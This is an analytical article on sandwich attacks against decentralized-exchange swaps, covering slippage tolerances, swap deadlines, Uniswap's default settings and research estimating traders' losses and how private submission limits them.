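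Most of the difference goes to the liquidity providers as fees. They appear to gain from sandwich attacks, since the bot's trades add to the pool's volume. Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer (2023) point out in *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on Decentralized Exchanges* that attacks may also drive traders away, which would cost the providers fees.

The proof depends on the price used to value the loss. If X and Y still trade one for one on other exchanges, the bot's 0.106 X is worth more than the 0.091 Y that the victim lost. The victim's sale made X cheap in this pool, so an arbitrageur would have bought X next. In its second trade, the bot takes a little of that arbitrage profit along with the victim's money.

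The bound is still useful to a trader. At the pool's price, a sandwich attack can take at most the difference between the swap's output without the attack and the trader's minimum.

### Ordered bundles

The calculations above assume that the three trades execute in the right order. In the first years of these attacks, a bot could try to secure that order only through the fees it offered. Zhou and colleagues found that about 79% of Ethereum's blocks listed transactions by the fee offered per unit of gas. A bot would therefore offer one wei (the smallest unit of ether) more than the victim for its first trade and one wei less for its second.

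One risk was that the second trade would arrive too late for the block, leaving the bot holding Y while others could trade before it sold. In the example, an arbitrageur might bring the pool back to one X per Y first. The bot's 0.524 Y would then sell for about 0.52 X, less than it had paid.

Other bots were also a danger to the attacker. The first bot to trade uses up the whole margin above the victim's minimum. If a second bot buys as well, the victim's swap reverts, and both bots are left with Y that they can only sell at a loss. A careful bot sets a limit on its own first trade so that the trade fails if another bot has already bought, but the bot still pays the network fee. Bots also drove up the fees by bidding against each other. Zhou and colleagues simulated an attack on someone selling 20 ether and found that competition between two bots cut each one's expected profit by 51.0%, while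 competition among ten cut it by 91.5%.

Even miners took a risk when they attacked, because their block could lose to a competing block, which would expose the attack without carrying it out. *Transaction sandwiches* describes how another miner could then include only the attacker's first purchase and sell tokens at the higher price that purchase had caused.

Bundles removed most of these risks. A bot copies the victim's signed transaction from the mempool, puts it between its own two trades, and submits all three as one bundle. It doesn't need the victim's cooperation, because a signed transaction is valid no matter who submits it. Flashbots made this common by passing such bundles to miners, who put them at the start of the block with the order intact. Heimbach and Wattenhofer call such attacks virtually risk-free and cite a count of more than 84,000 sandwiched transactions on Uniswap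 in April 2021.

Builders now order the transactions in a block, as miners once did. When more bots find the same victim, they have to offer more of the profit to get the position they want, so much of it can go to whoever orders the block. In *Mechanism Design for Automated Market Makers*, Chan, Wu and Shi describe the returns from controlling a block's contents and order as risk-free. A later section covers what the attacks cost traders today and how well private submission works against them.

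### The minimum as information for the attacker

To plan the attack, the bot needs only the pool's reserves, the amount the victim is selling, and the minimum output, all of which are public. The amount it can take depends on the gap between that minimum and what the pool would currently pay.

That gap can grow while the transaction waits. If another trader sells 1 Y into the pool first, the swap of 10 X would bring 9.240 Y, but the signed minimum is still 8.975 Y. A bot can now put in 1.519 X and take out 1.822 X, for a profit of 0.303 X, nearly three times as much as before. The trader signed a 1% tolerance but receives 2.9% less than the pool would have paid without the attack. If the price moves the other way, a bot can take less. After someone else sells 0.5 X, the swap would bring 8.980 Y, and an attack would earn only about 0.006 X.

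The bot can also push the victim's output down to the minimum without trading first. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack by a liquidity provider, who withdraws tokens from the pool just before the victim's swap and puts them back afterwards. The withdrawal makes the victim's order larger relative to the reserves, which increases its price impact. In the example pool, withdrawing about 10% of the reserves reduces the output from 9.066 to 8.975 Y. The attacker gives up the fee on the victim's trade, but the attack worked 20 times out of 20 in the researchers' tests.

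In each of these attacks, the victim's swap stays within the terms the trader signed, and the contract can't detect the attack by checking that swap. If an ordinary trader had sold 0.529 X first, the reserves and the victim's output would have been the same.

A trader sets the minimum output as worst-case protection, but when an attack is profitable, it is roughly the amount the trader should expect to receive. Similarly, a seller who tells a buyer the lowest price they would accept will usually get that price. More generally, if a bounded approval states the worst acceptable result, an adversary can use it to work out how much there is to take. This does harm only if the adversary can read the limit before execution and can move the result towards it for less than the difference is worth. The trader selling 0.1 X also publishes a loose minimum, but no bot can profit from it.

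A tighter minimum leaves less for an attacker to take but makes the swap more likely to fail. HackerNoon notes that a failed swap reveals that the trader wants to buy and will probably try again, so someone who bought in the meantime may still profit. It also suggests that bots might one day block trades that don't leave them a small margin. In the example pool, blocking the 10 X swap with an input of 0.6 X would cost the bot 0.0036 X each time, plus network fees. That would make sense only if enough traders responded by loosening their minimums.

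## What does a deadline protect against that a minimum output does not?

A deadline limits how long a swap can wait, which even a tight minimum does not. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, an answer explained deadlines by changes in price, and a user asked whether the minimum already takes care of those. It does if the price falls and the swap executes soon. But the minimum is a fixed number, and the longer the swap waits, the less the minimum reflects the current market price. A swap that meets the minimum can also execute after the trader no longer wants it.

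### How a swap can wait for hours

Ethereum's transaction format has no expiry date. A signed swap stays valid until it enters a block or another transaction from the same account replaces it.

If the trader caps the total price per unit of gas at 12 gwei and the base fee stays above that all afternoon, the swap waits all afternoon. Uniswap's *Why did my transaction fail?* gives a low limit on network costs as a reason a swap may reach its deadline.

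Nodes may drop a low-fee transaction from a crowded mempool, but anyone who kept a copy can resubmit it, and the signature will still be valid. CodeHawks' *Incorrect deadline for swapping* (2023) describes waits of hours, days, weeks or even longer. Without a deadline, the router treats a swap delayed this long like one signed a few seconds ago.

### When the price improves

Take the order to sell 10 X for at least 8.975 Y, and suppose that X becomes about 11% more expensive on other exchanges while the order waits. Arbitrageurs buy X from the pool until it holds about 95.0 X and 105.3 Y. The pool would now pay 10 Y for the trader's 10 X, but the signed minimum hasn't moved. Measured against the current price, the tolerance has become

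1 − 8.975 / 10 = 10.2%

All of this is open to a sandwich attack. In the same model, a bot can put in 5.55 X and take out 6.63 X, a profit of 1.08 X. When the trader signed, the bot could have made at most 0.106 X.

A stricter tolerance would have helped only slightly. At 0.1% the gap would now be 9.4%, and even with the minimum set at the full quote of 9.066 Y, it would be 9.3%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the price rise, which the trader couldn't have known about when choosing the minimum.

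CodeHawks' *Strategy can miss capturing funds from positive slippage* (2024) gives an example in which Alice submits a swap to sell one ether at a market rate of $2,500, with a minimum of $2,475. Network fees spike, her swap gets stuck, and by the time fees come down the rate is $3,000. A bot sandwiches the swap, and she loses roughly $500. *Using block.timestamp as deadline exposes users to sandwich attacks* (2023) describes the general case, in which the bot gets the original slippage tolerance plus the whole favourable price move.

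Alice received the $2,475 she had agreed to, but she had agreed to it as the worst result of a trade at $2,500, and that limit was reasonable only in that market. With a 20-minute deadline, her late swap would have reverted. She would still have had her ether, at its new price, and could have asked for a new quote.

A 20-minute deadline limits how long the price can move before the swap executes, and therefore how far out of date the minimum is likely to be. It doesn't help if the price jumps within those 20 minutes.

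### When the price falls and comes back

Now suppose X falls instead, and the pool would pay only 8 Y. If a builder includes the swap at this point, it reverts. The trader pays the network fee, and the order is finished. But if no builder includes the swap, for example because its fee is still too low, it remains valid. Two days later the price recovers to the point where the pool would pay 9 Y, and the swap executes.

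A swap that executes late may give the trader an acceptable price for a trade they no longer want. For example, they may have needed Y for a payment, found it elsewhere, and now want to keep their X. A minimum output doesn't protect against this because it only limits the price. CodeHawks' *SmartVaultV3#swap lacks deadline check* (2023) lists execution "when the user does not want to swap anymore" as a separate harm from a worse price.

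Some traders want an order that waits for a price, and exchanges offer limit orders for this purpose. A limit order may reasonably stand for days because the trader chooses a price at which they would be glad to sell at any time until it expires. The minimum output of 8.975 Y, by contrast, is simply 1% below whatever the pool offered at signing.

### The order as a free option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price until a certain date. Buyers normally pay for that right. Whoever controls the execution of a pending swap gets a similar right without paying the trader for it. They can have the trader's 10 X sold for 8.975 Y or leave the order alone.

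Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, applied this idea to market makers, the dealers who post prices at which they will buy and sell. The dealer's selling price gives better-informed traders a call option, and the buying price gives them a put, the right to sell. The dealer recovers the cost of these options by widening the spread between the two prices, and the spread has to be wider for assets whose returns vary more. A trader with a pending swap also gives others an option, but has no other customers to recover the cost from.

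If V is the amount the pool would pay now, the option is worth V − 8.975 Y when that is positive and zero otherwise. At signing it is worth 0.091 Y. Suppose V is then equally likely to rise or fall by 1 Y. The option would be worth 1.091 Y after the rise and nothing after the fall, an average of 0.545 Y. The expected price hasn't changed, but the option is worth about six times as much because its holder gains from a rise and doesn't have to trade after a fall. For the same reason, the option is worth more when price changes are larger or when there is more time for small changes to add up.

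Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, gives a rough idea of the amounts. The table assumes no interest and a V that moves at random by a typical 4% or 8% a day:

| Time until the deadline | Option value at 4% a day | Option value at 8% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.091 Y | 0.097 Y |
| 1 day | 0.19 Y | 0.34 Y |
| 3 days | 0.30 Y | 0.54 Y |
| 30 days | 0.83 Y | 1.61 Y |

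With a 20-minute deadline, the value comes almost entirely from the 1% tolerance the trader chose. Without a deadline, the value would be 9% to 18% of the quote after 30 days.

These figures overstate the risk for most swaps because they are calculated for an option that one party holds alone and can wait until the last moment to use. Any builder can include a swap from Ethereum's public mempool, so a builder who waits for a better price may lose the swap to another. Validators know in advance when their turn comes, but each controls only its own blocks, so the next validator can include a swap that the previous one held back. This limits the risk described in a 2024 CodeHawks finding, that a malicious validator could hold a swap back indefinitely.

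The assumption fits layer-2 networks better. These networks process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results on it. On many of them, a single operator, the sequencer, decides the order of transactions. Another CodeHawks finding describes how a sequencer could hold a swap until it can extract the full slippage tolerance. The finding was rated low severity on the grounds that users already trust the sequencer.

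### Deadlines that never arrive

Many swaps go through another contract, such as an investment fund's, which calls the exchange's router. That contract has to supply a deadline, and developers often use `block.timestamp`, the time of the block executing the transaction. The router then compares that time with the same value, so the deadline check passes however old the transaction is.

The sample code in Uniswap's v2 guide, *Implement a Swap*, does this. The guide's safety advice covers only how to find a reliable price for the minimum, so a developer who copies the example gets a price limit but no time limit.

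Adding a margin to `block.timestamp` inside the contract doesn't fix the problem. CodeHawks' *SmartVaultV3::swap() deadline parameter is too low* (2023) wrongly treats `block.timestamp` as a deadline that is too short, and suggests `block.timestamp + 60` as a fallback. But the contract calculates this at execution, so the deadline is always a minute away. *Uniswap liquidity provision has unnecessary deadline*, from an audit by the security firm Zellic, criticizes a contract that added two minutes to `block.timestamp`.

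The contract cannot determine when the trader signed or which quote the trader saw, so the trader has to sign a deadline along with the minimum. In the fix shown in OWASP's *SCWE-141*, an entry in a catalogue of smart-contract weaknesses, the outer function takes a deadline as an argument, checks it, and passes it to the router. Once the outer function has checked the deadline, passing `block.timestamp` to the router would be harmless.

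Programs that build transactions outside the blockchain can make a similar mistake. The Python function `swap_with_slippage_protection`, documented in Trading Strategy's *uniswap_v2.swap*, sets the deadline by default to 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 seconds after the start of 1970, about 292 billion years from now. Its default tolerance is only 0.001%. The function's code, in web3-ethereum-defi's *Source code for eth_defi.uniswap_v2.swap*, includes a warning that the swap may revert if the tolerance is set to zero, but no warning about the deadline. With these defaults, almost any fall in price makes the swap fail, while a rise of any size at any later date leaves the swap open to attack.

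Developers have mostly accepted such findings. Code4rena is another platform for finding flaws in contracts. In its *Particle Protocol* (2023), a reviewer reported a `block.timestamp` deadline in a lending and trading service, and the developer replied "Good practice to learn!" and promised to fix it. In Code4rena's *Asymmetry Finance afETH Invitational* (2023), the contract had a minimum output but no deadline. Its developers added a deadline to deposits and withdrawals, and reviewers confirmed the fix.

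CodeHawks judges have been less consistent. They first rejected *Incorrect deadline for swapping* as not severe enough, then accepted it with medium severity. They also rejected Alice's case at first, then accepted it with low severity. In the finding about malicious validators, the judge agreed that `block.timestamp` makes the protection useless but still rejected the finding as not severe enough. CodeHawks' *Use of `block.timestamp` as Swap Deadline Offers No Price Protection* (2024) was classed as a "Known issue".

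The judges had some reason to hesitate, because the trader loses money only if the swap is delayed, the price moves, and someone takes advantage, and the findings describe scenarios rather than recorded losses. But a deadline requires only one more function argument, so even a modest risk justifies it.

### How short a deadline can be

According to Uniswap, the default deadline in its interface is 30 minutes, and the trader can change it to anything from one minute to three days. Another of its help pages still gives the default as 20 minutes. On layer-2 networks, the default was 5 minutes, according to Vulners' *Missing transaction expiration check* (2023), a copy of an audit finding.

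A deadline that is too short makes honest swaps fail. *Trading in CEXs and DEXs with Priority Fees and Stochastic Delays* (2026) offers a simple way to estimate how often. It models the wait as random, with an exponential distribution whose average depends on the priority fee. If the average wait is m, the chance of missing a deadline of length T is e^(−T/m):

| Deadline | Missed if the average wait is 30 seconds | Missed if the average wait is 10 minutes |
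|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14% | 90% |
| 5 minutes | less than 0.01% | 61% |
| 30 minutes | practically never | 5% |

In this model, five minutes is plenty for a swap that offers an adequate fee, but half an hour is sometimes too short for one that offers too little, and raising the fee helps more than extending the deadline. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, a swap that has already waited 20 minutes has the same expected remaining wait as a new one with the same fee. Real congestion can be worse, since a fee spike delays all the low-paying swaps at once for as long as it lasts.

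The interface usually sets the deadline when it prepares the swap, so some of the allowed time passes before the network sees the transaction, while the trader reads the wallet's prompt or looks for the device that holds their key. *Error*, a help page for the MetaMask wallet, attributes the "expiry passed" message to the user waiting too long or submitting the swap just as the quotes were about to refresh. On Ethereum, a one-minute deadline covers only about five blocks. When less time remains, a builder who wants the swap to fail also doesn't have to keep it out of blocks for as long.

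A trader whose swap expires loses at most a network fee and has to get a new quote, which may be worse. A trader whose stale swap executes can lose a percentage of the whole trade. A large order in a volatile market should therefore have a shorter deadline than a small exchange of two dollar-backed tokens. For this reason, a CodeHawks finding on a contract that stores one deadline for everybody recommends setting it for each trade instead.

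### Cancelling a pending swap

A trader who notices a stuck swap can try to cancel it. The network executes each account's transactions in numbered order and accepts each number only once. To cancel the swap, the wallet signs an empty transaction with the same number and a higher fee, as described in Uniswap's *My transaction has been pending for a long time*. Whichever of the two enters a block first makes the other invalid.

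The empty transaction has to pay the current network fee. If the base fee has risen to 30 gwei, cancelling with a tip of 2 gwei costs 21,000 × 32 gwei, or 0.000672 ether. Waiting for fees to fall would be cheaper but riskier. While the base fee is above the swap's cap of 12 gwei, the swap can't execute, so a builder can include only the cancellation. Once the base fee drops below the cap, the builder can include either one. If the price has moved in the trader's favour, a bot may offer the builder more for the swap than the cancellation pays, so cancelling becomes less reliable as the order gets more out of date.

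Revoking the router's token allowance in a later transaction doesn't stop a pending swap. Transactions from the same account execute in nonce order, so the revocation has to wait for the swap.

Orders that an exchange keeps off the blockchain are simpler to end. *From x\*y=k to Uniswap Hooks* (2024) notes that on Matcha, which offers limit orders, cancelling an order early costs a small network fee, while letting it expire is free. An ordinary swap can no longer trade the tokens after its deadline, but the transaction may still be pending. A builder can include it and collect a fee even though it reverts. The account's later transactions have to wait until that happens or the trader replaces the pending transaction.

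## How wide should the slippage tolerance be?

The trader selling 10 X has to choose a tolerance without knowing which trades will run first. At 1%, a bot can take 0.106 X from the swap. At 0.1%, it can take only a tenth of that, but the swap fails if anybody sells as little as 0.06 X first.

Which of these two risks is larger depends on the size of the trade, because an attack takes a percentage of the trade and the network fee does not. *Don't Let MEV Slip* (2023) breaks down the costs of 534,198 trades made through Uniswap's own interface in two pools. Network fees were the main cost of small trades, and slippage was by far the largest cost of large ones.

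For years, Uniswap and Sushiswap (a rival exchange built from a copy of Uniswap's code) suggested a slippage tolerance of 0.5% for every trade. Heimbach and Wattenhofer argue that no single percentage suits all trades, and they derive two thresholds that a trader can use to calculate a suitable one.

### When an attack cannot pay for itself

Suppose a swap costs b in network fees. The bot's two trades then cost at least 2b. Its gain can't exceed the victim's loss, which is at most the tolerance s times the quoted output. The attack therefore can't pay if

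s × output < 2b

which means that any tolerance below

s_a = 2b / output

is safe. Where the paper derives this rule, it prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would make the loosest tolerances the safest. Its simulation uses the correct version.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer assume that a swap costs $4, which was realistic when they wrote:

| Quoted output | s_a |
|---|---|
| $10 | 80% |
| $100 | 8% |
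| $1,000 | 0.8% |
| $10,000 | 0.08% |
| $100,000 | 0.008% |

By this measure, a 0.5% tolerance was safe for a $1,000 trade but about six times too high for a $10,000 one. Uniswap's interface made the problem worse. When users entered a tolerance just below s_a for a $10 or $100 trade, it warned them about front-running, although no attack could have been profitable. For a $10,000 trade, it warned that the recommended tolerance might make the swap fail and suggested a higher one.

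The threshold is often stricter than it needs to be, because it leaves out the pool's own fee. Adding the network cost to the earlier approximation for the bot's profit gives a more exact limit:

s = 2b / (d + d²/x − f × x)

For a $40,000 sale in a pool that holds $10 million of each token and charges a 0.3% fee, the bracket comes to $10,160. An attack therefore becomes profitable at a tolerance of about 0.08%, whereas s_a is only 0.02%.

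In other cases s_a is too high. A bot can put several victims' trades between its own two and pay the network fee only once, so a trade too small to attack alone may still be worth including. Chemaya, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Default* that about 6% of successful attacks in March 2023 had more than one victim.

### When failures cost as much as an attack

A tolerance below s_a may be so tight that ordinary trading makes the swap fail repeatedly. Heimbach and Wattenhofer estimate the cost of each failure. A failed swap uses about a quarter of the gas of a successful one, or 0.25b, and a rise in the base fee before the next attempt can add another 0.125b. The price has also moved against the trader by more than the tolerance, or the swap would have gone through. If this move averages a fraction E of the output, one failure costs 0.375b + E × output.

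The second attempt can fail too, and so can the third. If each fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is p + p² + p³ and so on, which adds up to p / (1 − p). As a fraction of the output, the expected cost of failure is therefore

p / (1 − p) × (0.375b / output + E)

An attack costs the trader the fraction s. A wider tolerance raises this cost and lowers the expected cost of failure. The second threshold, s_r, is the tolerance at which the two costs are equal.

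To find s_r, the trader needs to know how often the price moves by a given amount between blocks. Heimbach and Wattenhofer estimate this from the last 2,000 blocks, or about seven hours of trading. They found 200 blocks too few for an accurate estimate, while using 20,000 added little accuracy and made the estimate slower to reflect changes.

In their data, the pool of ether and USDC, a dollar-backed token, was the most active. A tolerance of 0.27% there would have failed in about 1% of blocks, 0.097% in 5%, and 0.030% in 10%. The table applies the formula to a $10,000 trade with a $4 network cost. The average price moves are assumptions, chosen to fit those failure rates:

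| Tolerance | Chance of failure | Average move after a failure (assumed) | Expected cost of failures | Cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 1% | 0.50% | $0.52 | $27 |
| 0.097% | 5% | 0.23% | $1.29 | $9.70 |
| 0.030% | 10% | 0.14% | $1.72 | $3.00 |

Even at 0.030%, failures cost less than an attack would, so s_r is lower still, at roughly 0.02%.

Tolerances this small work because prices in a pool change little from one block to the next. The average change in the USDC–ether pool was 0.018%. Pools with less trading often hold more obscure tokens, but their average change tended to be even smaller because many blocks pass without a trade.

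### The algorithm and its test

The algorithm calculates both thresholds for each trade. If s_r is below s_a, it sets the tolerance just under s_a. No attack is profitable there, so a tighter limit would only cause more failures. If s_r is above s_a, it sets the tolerance to s_r, because ruling out an attack would mean risking failures that cost the trader more than the attack would.

Setting the tolerance at s_r, where the two costs are equal, keeps their sum within twice the minimum, though it does not minimize it. The sum at s_r is 2s_r. With any wider tolerance, an attack alone costs at least s_r, and with any tighter one, failures alone cost at least s_r, so no tolerance can bring the total below s_r.

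Heimbach and Wattenhofer tested the algorithm on eight Uniswap pools over 120,000 blocks in January 2021. In every block and every pool they simulated trades of five sizes, from $10 to $100,000, first with their own tolerance and then with Uniswap's 0.5%. These are the results for the USDC–ether pool, with 120,000 simulated trades in each row:

| Trade | Tolerance | Failed | Attacked | Average cost per trade |
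|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Algorithm | 36 | 0 | $0.004 |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 253 | 0 | $0.016 |
| $10,000 | Algorithm | 6,814 | 0 | $1.44 |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 253 | 119,747 | $51.04 |
| $100,000 | Algorithm | 14,697 | 101,371 | $31.79 |
| $100,000 | 0.5% | 253 | 119,747 | $501.40 |

For the $10,000 trade, the algorithm accepted 27 times as many failures as the fixed tolerance but cost far less. Across the eight pools, the fixed tolerance cost 36 to 312 times as much as the algorithm at this size. At $100,000, s_r was often above s_a in the busiest pool, so the algorithm could reduce the size of the attacks but rarely prevent them. In the quieter pool of ether and the token LINK, bots would have attacked fewer than 3% of the $100,000 trades.

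The simulation counts a trade as attacked whenever s × output is at least 2b, which assumes that a bot takes every such opportunity and that the pool's fee never deters it. But in a pool with a 0.3% fee and more than about $3.3 million of each token, no attack on a $10,000 trade would be profitable at any tolerance. The $51 is therefore a worst case under the model, and the algorithm's advantage in practice is probably smaller than these ratios suggest.

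### Cheaper transactions call for tighter limits

Lower network fees also make attacks cheaper. When Heimbach and Wattenhofer repeated their simulation with a swap cost of $2, the threshold s_a for a $1,000 trade fell from 0.8% to 0.4%. Uniswap's 0.5% tolerance was now above the threshold, and the average cost of using it in the USDC–ether pool rose from under two cents to $5.51 per trade.

Fees have since fallen much further. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) warns developers not to rely on the fee levels of 2021 to 2023, and gives an average of about 0.5 gwei for April 2026. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* sampled 40 blocks on 26 November 2026 and found a median price of 0.062 gwei. The median Uniswap swap through a single pool used 174,617 units of gas, which at that day's ether price of $1,692 cost about $0.018. The table uses the same amount of gas for April:

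| Network cost of a swap | s_a for $1,000 | s_a for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 (the paper's assumption) | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| $0.21 (April 2026) | 0.041% | 0.0041% |
| $0.018 (26 November 2026) | 0.0037% | 0.00037% |

A trader could not even enter the last two values in Uniswap's programming interface, which accepts percentages with at most two decimal places.

The other threshold, s_r, hardly changes, because most of the cost of a failed swap comes from the price move. In the $10,000 example, s_r would still be about 0.02% if prices moved as they did in January 2021. That is now far above s_a, so the algorithm would set the tolerance to s_r, and a bot could take about $2.

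For most trades today, then, the network fee no longer keeps bots away, but the pool's fee still can. The earlier threshold for a single trade, the pool's fee times its reserve, gives these minimum pool sizes:

| Trade | Reserve of each token needed with a 0.3% fee | With a 0.05% fee |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $333,000 | $2 million |
| $10,000 | $3.3 million | $20 million |
| $100,000 | $33 million | $200 million |

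For a v3 pool, the relevant figure is the reserve a v2 pool would need to have the same price impact. A trader in a large enough pool can use a looser tolerance, which still lets the swap execute after an ordinary fall in price. In a smaller pool, a tolerance near s_r makes more sense.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer advise traders to split very large orders into smaller ones. This costs almost nothing at two cents a swap, but the smaller orders should not all be in the mempool at the same time, because a bot can attack them as a group.

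### Uniswap changes its default

On 16 March 2023, Uniswap replaced its fixed 0.5% default with one calculated for each trade. The new default was the network cost of the swap divided by the value of the trade, with a lower bound of 0.1% and an upper bound of 5%. Between the bounds, this is half of s_a, because the formula includes the cost of one swap and an attacker pays for two. With a $4 network cost, a $1,000 trade would get a default of 0.4%, below the s_a of 0.8% at which an attack could be profitable. At the same network cost, the lower bound applies to trades of $4,000 or more, and above $8,000 the default is again higher than s_a.

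Sushiswap kept its 0.5% tolerance, so Chemaya and colleagues could use it as a control group. For both exchanges, they compared 1 to 15 March with the period from the end of a short trial phase to the end of the month.

A transaction doesn't include the slippage percentage the trader chose, so the researchers had to infer it. Their Ethereum node recorded when each swap arrived in the mempool. They looked up the pool's state at that moment, calculated the quote the trader must have seen, and compared it with the minimum the trader had signed. This worked for 1,187,141 swaps on Uniswap and 19,111 on Sushiswap.

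Before the change, 24% of the Uniswap swaps and 67% of the Sushiswap swaps used the default of 0.5%. People tend to keep whatever setting they are given, which economists call the default effect. Some traders might have picked 0.5% themselves, but most were evidently following the default, because only 4.7% of Uniswap swaps still used 0.5% once Uniswap had fully introduced the new default. The share at 0.1%, the new lower bound, grew about sixfold to 11%.

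To measure losses, Chemaya and colleagues searched for pairs of opposite trades in the same pool and block, made by the same wallet or with matching amounts, with at least one other person's trade between them. They found 36,158 attacks in the pools they studied, which cost victims $16.6 million in total. The median loss was about $70 and the average was $459, so a minority of large losses made up much of the total.

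The next table adds the fees for failed swaps to the losses from attacks and divides the sum by the value traded:

| Group | Loss per $100 before | Loss per $100 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap, all users | $0.0371 | $0.0168 | −54.7% |
| Uniswap, default users | $0.1366 | $0.0137 | −90.0% |
| Sushiswap, all users | $0.0816 | $0.0706 | −13.5% |
| Sushiswap, default users | $0.1369 | $0.1302 | −4.9% |

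Before Uniswap changed its default slippage tolerance, default users on Uniswap and Sushiswap had almost identical losses, which makes the comparison between them fairly convincing. After the change, default users' losses fell by 90% on Uniswap and stayed nearly the same on Sushiswap. If Uniswap's losses would otherwise have followed Sushiswap's, the new default reduced losses by about 48% for all Uniswap users and 89% for default users.

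The two Uniswap figures are also consistent with each other. If other users' losses stayed the same, a 90% fall in default users' losses would produce the overall fall of 54.7% as long as default users made about a sixth of all trades by value.

The simulation assumed that large trades with a tolerance of 0.5% lose nearly all of that 0.5%. But before the change, actual users who kept the default setting lost 0.137% on average, across trades of all sizes.

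### The cost of failed swaps

A tighter default could have done harm by making more swaps fail. Chemaya and colleagues found 8,705 swaps in March that failed because of their slippage limit, costing their senders $79,457 in network fees, about $9 per swap. Losses from attacks were 200 to 300 times as large. The researchers conclude that Uniswap's new default added little or nothing to the cost of failures.

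It also reports that 81% of swaps executed at exactly the price the trader had seen. Chemaya and colleagues take this as a sign that Uniswap could set the slippage tolerance below 0.1%.

Both figures make tight limits look slightly better than they are. The failure costs include only network fees, whereas Heimbach and Wattenhofer also count the worse price on the next attempt. The 81% covers only successful swaps, so it leaves out those that failed because the price had moved too far. The ratio of 200 to 300 reflects the tolerances people were using at the time, and many more swaps would have failed if everyone had chosen 0.02%. Still, the gap is so large that traders as a group were clearly setting their tolerances too loose.

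### Limits of the study

The study covers one unusual month. USDC briefly fell well below a dollar on the weekend of 11 March, before the change, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Total losses from attacks also fell by about half on Sushiswap, from $21,596 to $10,934 a day, although nothing had changed there. The study corrects for some of this by dividing losses by the value traded and comparing Uniswap with Sushiswap. But Sushiswap was a small control group, with about 1% of Uniswap's volume in the pools studied.

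The group of default users is also uncertain. Before the change, it included everyone with an inferred tolerance between 0.45% and 0.55%, and afterwards it included everyone whose inferred tolerance was within 20% of the value the new formula would have given them. A trader who had always typed in 0.1% could therefore count as a default user only in the second period, which would make the new default look better. Chemaya and colleagues also did not try to separate people from bots.

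The analysis of losses covered only pools with widely traded tokens and activity on every day of the month. These 824 pools, out of 18,877, accounted for nearly half of all transactions. The results provide little evidence about new and thinly traded tokens.

Repeating the study today would be difficult. In March 2023, the node received 98.6% of the relevant swaps through the public mempool before they executed. If about 80% of transactions now go through private channels, the same method would miss most transactions.

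### Uniswap's default today

Uniswap now says its automatic tolerance ranges from 0.5% to 5% on the web, depending on network cost and swap size. In its wallet app the range is 0.5% to 5.5%, and users can't manually set a tolerance above 20%. Uniswap's *What is Slippage?* (2025) still describes the web default as "usually between 0.1% and 5%", so the company's pages give different lower bounds.

The lower bound is now the most important part of the rule. If Uniswap still divides the network cost by the value of the trade, a cost of $0.018 gives more than 0.5% only for swaps under about $3.70, and all larger swaps would get the lower bound. On Ethereum, the adaptive default would then amount to a fixed 0.5%, the setting Uniswap gave up in 2023. A bot could take at most about $10 from a $10,000 trade with a lower bound of 0.1%, but up to $50 with 0.5%, unless the pool's fee or private submission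 protects the swap. Sushiswap's automatic setting is also 0.5%, according to Sushi's *settings for swap*.

For traders who set their own tolerance, Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) suggests 0.05% for a $100,000 swap between two dollar-backed tokens in a deep pool, which limits the loss to $50. For a swap of one ether into a new token with only $50,000 in its pool, it suggests 1% or more.

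The second suggestion is questionable. At November's prices and with a 0.3% fee, a bot could make about $17 from that swap if the tolerance were 1%. The quote already includes the trader's own price impact, so a wider tolerance is only useful for absorbing the effect of other people's trades. A swap for a new token that many people are buying at once may well need 1%, but a much tighter limit would do in a small pool where nobody else is trading.

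Other companies' apps and programs can also request quotes from Uniswap. Since 4 October 2026, Uniswap has rejected requests that neither specify a tolerance nor ask for an automatic one. According to its *Enforcement of Slippage Validation* (2026), Uniswap wants developers or their users to choose explicitly, because an implicit default "may not match their intent". In August, Uniswap had also removed a 20% cap on the tolerance for swaps through its pools (*Removal of API AMM slippageTolerance Cap*, 2026). A program can now request 100%, which sets the minimum output to zero.

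## How much do sandwich attacks cost now, and do private or auctioned orders stop them?

EigenPhi, a company that tracks trading on Ethereum, recorded more than 95,000 sandwich attacks between November 2024 and October 2025. It estimates that traders lost about $60 million a year. The bots that carried out the attacks kept about 5% of their revenue as profit, and most of the rest went to block builders.

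Losses used to be much higher. Chemaya and colleagues counted $16.6 million for March 2023 alone, and only in the pools they studied. Losses probably fell partly because bots see fewer swaps. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues found in *No Place to Hide* (2026) that the share of Ethereum swaps sent through the public mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a sandwich attack on 10 May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ether on a token called RATO. A bot bought RATO for 1.587 ether just before the trade and sold it for 1.642 ether just after, gaining about 0.055 ether, or $130. The trader received 157.4 million RATO, 5.8% less than the 167.1 million they would have received without the attack. At a 5% margin, the bot would have kept about $6.50 of the $130.

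### Why published totals differ

The 95,000 attacks can't be all of them, because *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) confirmed 117,581 attacks on public swaps in November and December 2024 alone. Heimbach and colleagues counted 1.79 million between July 2023 and June 2026, or about 1,630 a day. An EigenPhi sample from October 2022 to September 2024 averaged more than 4,400 a day.

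Much of the difference comes from how researchers recognize an attack. They usually look, as Chemaya and colleagues do, for opposite trades with somebody else's trade in between, but busy trading bots also produce this pattern by accident. Heimbach and colleagues therefore count a bot only if it has at least 100 such patterns, at least 60% of them made a profit, and their trades make up at least 25% of the bot's swaps.

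The total depends heavily on that last threshold. A single bot carried out 985,291 of the 1.79 million attacks, and they account for 29.3% of its swaps. A threshold of 33% would exclude this bot and lower the total to 0.76 million, while a threshold of 10% would raise the total to 2.74 million.

Dollar totals are also hard to compare because some studies add up victims' losses, while others add up bots' earnings before or after fees. If bots keep only 5% of their revenue, their total profits will be far below their victims' total losses.

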